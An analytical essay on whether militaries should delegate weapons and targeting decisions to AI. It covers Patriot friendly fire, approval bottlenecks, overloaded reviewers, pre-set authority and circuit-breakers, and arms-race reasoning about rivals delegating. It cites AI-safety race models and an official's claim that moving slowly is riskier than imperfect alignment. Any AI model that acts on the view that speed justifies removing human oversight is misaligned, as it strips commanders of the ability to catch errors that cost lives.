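The Army then tried to restrict the system. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that a briefing recommended manual operation and avoiding "autonomous fire units". The term may refer to batteries working apart from their headquarters, as "autonomous" did in the British inquiry. The Air Force went further and prohibited Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took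 Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned what harm the order might have done. Giving a machine too much authority can lead commanders to take nearly all of it away, and they then lose the speed they wanted from it.

### From missiles to buildings and campaigns

Automatic ship defense works partly because the problem is simple. Something flying at a ship at a mile a second is almost certainly a weapon. The captain also knows beforehand that he wants to destroy it, and the Navy can test a gun by firing practice missiles at it and counting how many it fails to hit.

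Choosing targets on land is different. A barracks and a school can look alike from above, as they apparently did in old data on Minab. Whether a building is worth destroying depends on the aims of the campaign, which often change. Nobody can repeat a campaign 200 times to measure how often the software chooses well, and there is very little experience of escalation decisions to learn from.

The Patriot case also shows how easily a good method can fail in a new setting. Engineers moved Safeguard's logic only from the edge of space to the lower sky, and its mistakes became much more dangerous. Moving from missile interception to target selection is a far bigger change. Machines' success at intercepting missiles is therefore good evidence for letting them do that, but very weak evidence for letting them choose which buildings to strike, direct campaigns or answer an enemy's attack.

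### Finding the main delay

Human approval is the main delay in some tasks but not in others. Removing the approval step helps only where it takes up much of the total time, as the bottleneck formula predicts.

| Task | Main source of delay | Likely gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Shooting down a missile close to a ship** | A person's reaction time | Possibly the whole ship |
| **Repairing a newly disclosed software flaw** | Testing, approval and installation | Large if attackers need only minutes |
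| **Hitting a soldier with a small drone in Ukraine** | Often the drone's flight | Usually a quarter of the time or less |
| **Finding Scud launchers in 1991** | Locating the launcher | Very little |
| **Striking Iran after the first day** | Probably aircraft, crews and munitions | Probably a longer queue |
| **Getting counter-drone weapons to troops** | Buying and fielding them | None |

The delay with counter-drone weapons comes from the people who approve buying and fielding them, not the people who approve shots. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is trying to reform this lengthy approval process. Letting software fire without permission wouldn't get the weapons to bases any sooner.

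### The overloaded reviewer

The best reason for skeptics to worry about human approval is that it can become the main source of delay when AI speeds up the other steps. Suppose a strike takes 20 minutes, including two for approval. If AI makes all the other steps ten times faster, they take 1.8 minutes instead of 18. Approval still takes two minutes, which is now more than half the total.

Hill and Gerras expect this to happen throughout the kill chain. The Pentagon assumes that people working with AI will do better than people or AI alone. Hill and Gerras doubt this will hold in high-intensity war. Even if people have abilities that machines lack, the setting may keep them from using those abilities. An overloaded officer can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everyone is overloaded, and soldiers don't like to give up, so most will improvise.

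An officer who approves strikes in batches is in practice only supervising the software. An officer can make his job easier by changing the software's settings, for example to extend deadlines or show less information on his screen, but this can disrupt other parts of the system that depend on his decisions.

This is a strong argument against approval that exists only on paper. It is a weaker argument for removing approval, because an overload can have two causes. Sometimes a single decision comes too quickly, as when a ship has three seconds to decide and a reviewer needs ten, and more reviewers can't fix that. They can help when the problem is too many decisions. If 500 drones arrive over ten minutes and each takes 15 seconds to assess, 13 people could keep up, provided that each drone leaves at least 15 seconds for someone to decide.

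It also matters who sets the pace. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who said of Lavender that the targets never ended and another 36,000 were waiting. Hamas wasn't forcing Israel to work through that list at any particular rate. The attacker sets the pace in a missile raid, but in an air campaign the side doing the bombing can often slow down. It may be overloading its reviewers simply because it wants more strikes.

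Hill and Gerras also challenge the case for human approval by citing research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, an AI designed to limit harm to people might make more compassionate choices than an officer assisted by AI. However, the research was about job applicants, not military targets, and neither professor cites an example of such an AI working in combat.

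Even a careful officer can review only what the software shows him. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert 2026), by an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which the reviewing officer at least sees the alternatives. In the triage trap, the software filters out the alternatives and shows him a single target. He may check that target thoroughly without learning that a better one existed, or that another explanation fits the evidence.

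### Authority agreed before the fight

If there isn't time to think during a fight, people can do more of the thinking beforehand. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) wants commanders to set the confidence level that software must reach before it acts, stress-test the software, and install automatic circuit-breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

Talbert accepts that some missile and drone defenses must run at machine speed but wants to slow deliberate strikes at chosen points. Where staffing allows, the person who finds a target should not also authorize the strike. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has made an initial judgment, and questioning a target should be as easy as approving it. The person in charge should give a one-sentence reason before a strike. This last rule may not achieve much now that software can draft the sentence, as Claude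 drafted legal justifications in the Iran campaign.

*The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli's commentary for the British research institute RUSI, compares two American operations against Iran. In June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners had spent years choosing and testing the weapons for these targets, so the pilots didn't have to decide what to hit or how many bombs to use. In February 2026, American forces used AI to help them hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Oktenli argues that the faster process removed the step where someone would have had to check the outdated information about the school in Minab.

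He admits that a few nuclear sites are much easier to prepare for than 1,000 targets, and that armies can't script most combat. But he argues that every operation should still have a point where someone checks the data and takes responsibility, and that outsiders should be able to inspect it afterward. That seems reasonable, since preparation helps only if someone has to do the checking. It is less clear that speed caused the failure at Minab, because planners had weeks to check a target that never moved.

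The comparison is also weak evidence of how well AI uses authority given to it in advance, because in 2025 the aircrews carried out a human plan. The strike on Fordow succeeded only as an operation, since eight months later the United States was at war with Iran and bombing Natanz again.

Oktenli's point about allies is harder to dismiss. Countries that join a coalition usually keep a "red card", the right to stay out of a strike that breaks their own rules. A British officer can't use that right if the software finds a target and passes it to a weapon within seconds. Britain would have to negotiate its limits beforehand and trust American software to apply them.

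Limits set in advance can also fail when people change them under pressure. The standby rule for Patriot launchers was meant to improve safety, but it led to an officer giving an order that had an effect the officer didn't intend. Commanders need to rehearse such rules with the people and software that will apply them, including what happens when one setting changes and another doesn't.

### Delegating because the other side might

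The argument's last step is that rivals will delegate decisions to AI. They might do so even if the machine-speed premise is false, because each government has to consider what the other believes.

Suppose a government thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that decision speed decides military outcomes. If speed is decisive, and a rival delegates decisions to AI while this government keeps human approval, the government expects a loss of 100. Delegating avoids that loss but adds a loss of 10 from accidents. If the government is sure that the rival will delegate, keeping human approval has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so delegating looks better. If it thinks the chance that the rival will delegate is q, the expected loss is 20q, and delegating looks better whenever q is above one half. Two governments could reason this way about each other and both delegate, although each thinks that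 speed probably isn't decisive.

If each government could prove that it wasn't delegating, q would fall and neither would need to delegate. Better evidence could also remove the reason to delegate. If it reduced the chance that the premise is true from 20 to 5 percent, the expected loss from keeping approval would be at most 5, and delegating wouldn't be worth the accidents whatever the rival did.

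A rival's false belief that its machines will win quickly can also be dangerous, because it makes the rival more likely to risk a war. Its neighbor may want faster defenses even if it thinks the belief is foolish. Michael Horowitz similarly argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fear of losing quickly can push countries to act sooner in a crisis. He added that outsiders can't easily tell how much freedom a weapon's software has, since a drone looks the same whether a person or a program is choosing its targets.

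The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which American ships in the blockade have software that automatically fires on any Soviet ship that tries to pass. If Soviet leaders believed this, they would know that continuing meant war and might turn back. But they might think the Americans were bluffing, and the Americans would struggle to prove otherwise. The software might also fire by mistake.

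Writers on AI safety have studied similar pressures among companies and countries developing AI. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. In their model, disaster was more likely when the teams were more hostile to each other. Surprisingly, it was also more likely when they knew more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. This does not contradict Horowitz, because knowing that a rival is strong is different from knowing that it still requires human approval.

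Paul Scharre warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that militaries could keep speeding up to match one another until all had less control and none had gained an advantage. Hegseth used the kind of reasoning that worries these writers when he said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He could still be right about a particular weapon. But the argument that a rival might delegate decisions to AI applies equally to missile defense, target selection and nuclear retaliation, so a government can't use it to decide which of them to automate.

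### The value of delay in a crisis

When President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, he and many of his advisers leaned toward bombing the missiles. Over the six days before he announced a response, they settled on a blockade instead. Kennedy said two months later that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

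Much shorter delays can help too. Scharre's book *Army of None* begins with an example from 26 September 1983. Just after midnight, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and soon reported four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

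A person with too little time may do no better than a machine, though. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems, covers Iran's shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. All 176 people on board died. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Petrov had more time and could check the alarm against other warning systems.

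Machines could provide some of this delay themselves. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An exchange's software then stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. White's circuit-breakers would pause weapons in a similar way, but a commander who suspected that the enemy had none would be tempted to switch his own off.

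Waiting can also be dangerous, since an air defense crew that delays may lose the base it is protecting. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) warns that several AI systems of varying reliability could each reinterpret the same event, producing a "digital fog of war". More time won't help a leader much if all his information comes from systems that share the same mistake. It helps most when new evidence is coming, as with the Tornado's changing flight path, and when he can still respond after waiting.

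### Reasons to delegate other than speed

Even if skeptics are right about speed, they may have no case against giving AI more authority, because there are other reasons to do so.

Accuracy is a possible reason to give AI authority that doesn't depend on speed. If a program makes fewer mistakes than tired officers when matching weapons to targets, a commander could reasonably let it do that job even with a week to spare. Tests of the program would have to include an enemy who is trying to fool it.

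Cost is another reason for autonomy that doesn't depend on decision speed. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its mission is to build and sustain "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". An army that fires a $4 million Patriot interceptor at a drone costing tens of thousands of dollars loses that exchange even when it hits. Cheap interceptors that one person can supervise in large numbers would help, even if that person makes decisions slowly. Hegseth named the project behind the command after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

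Lost communications may justify delegation too, since a drone with terminal guidance can finish its attack after jamming cuts off the pilot. For such cases, the 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets after losing contact. Letting the drone search for another target would require much more confidence that it could tell a tank from a tractor, or a fighting soldier from one trying to surrender.
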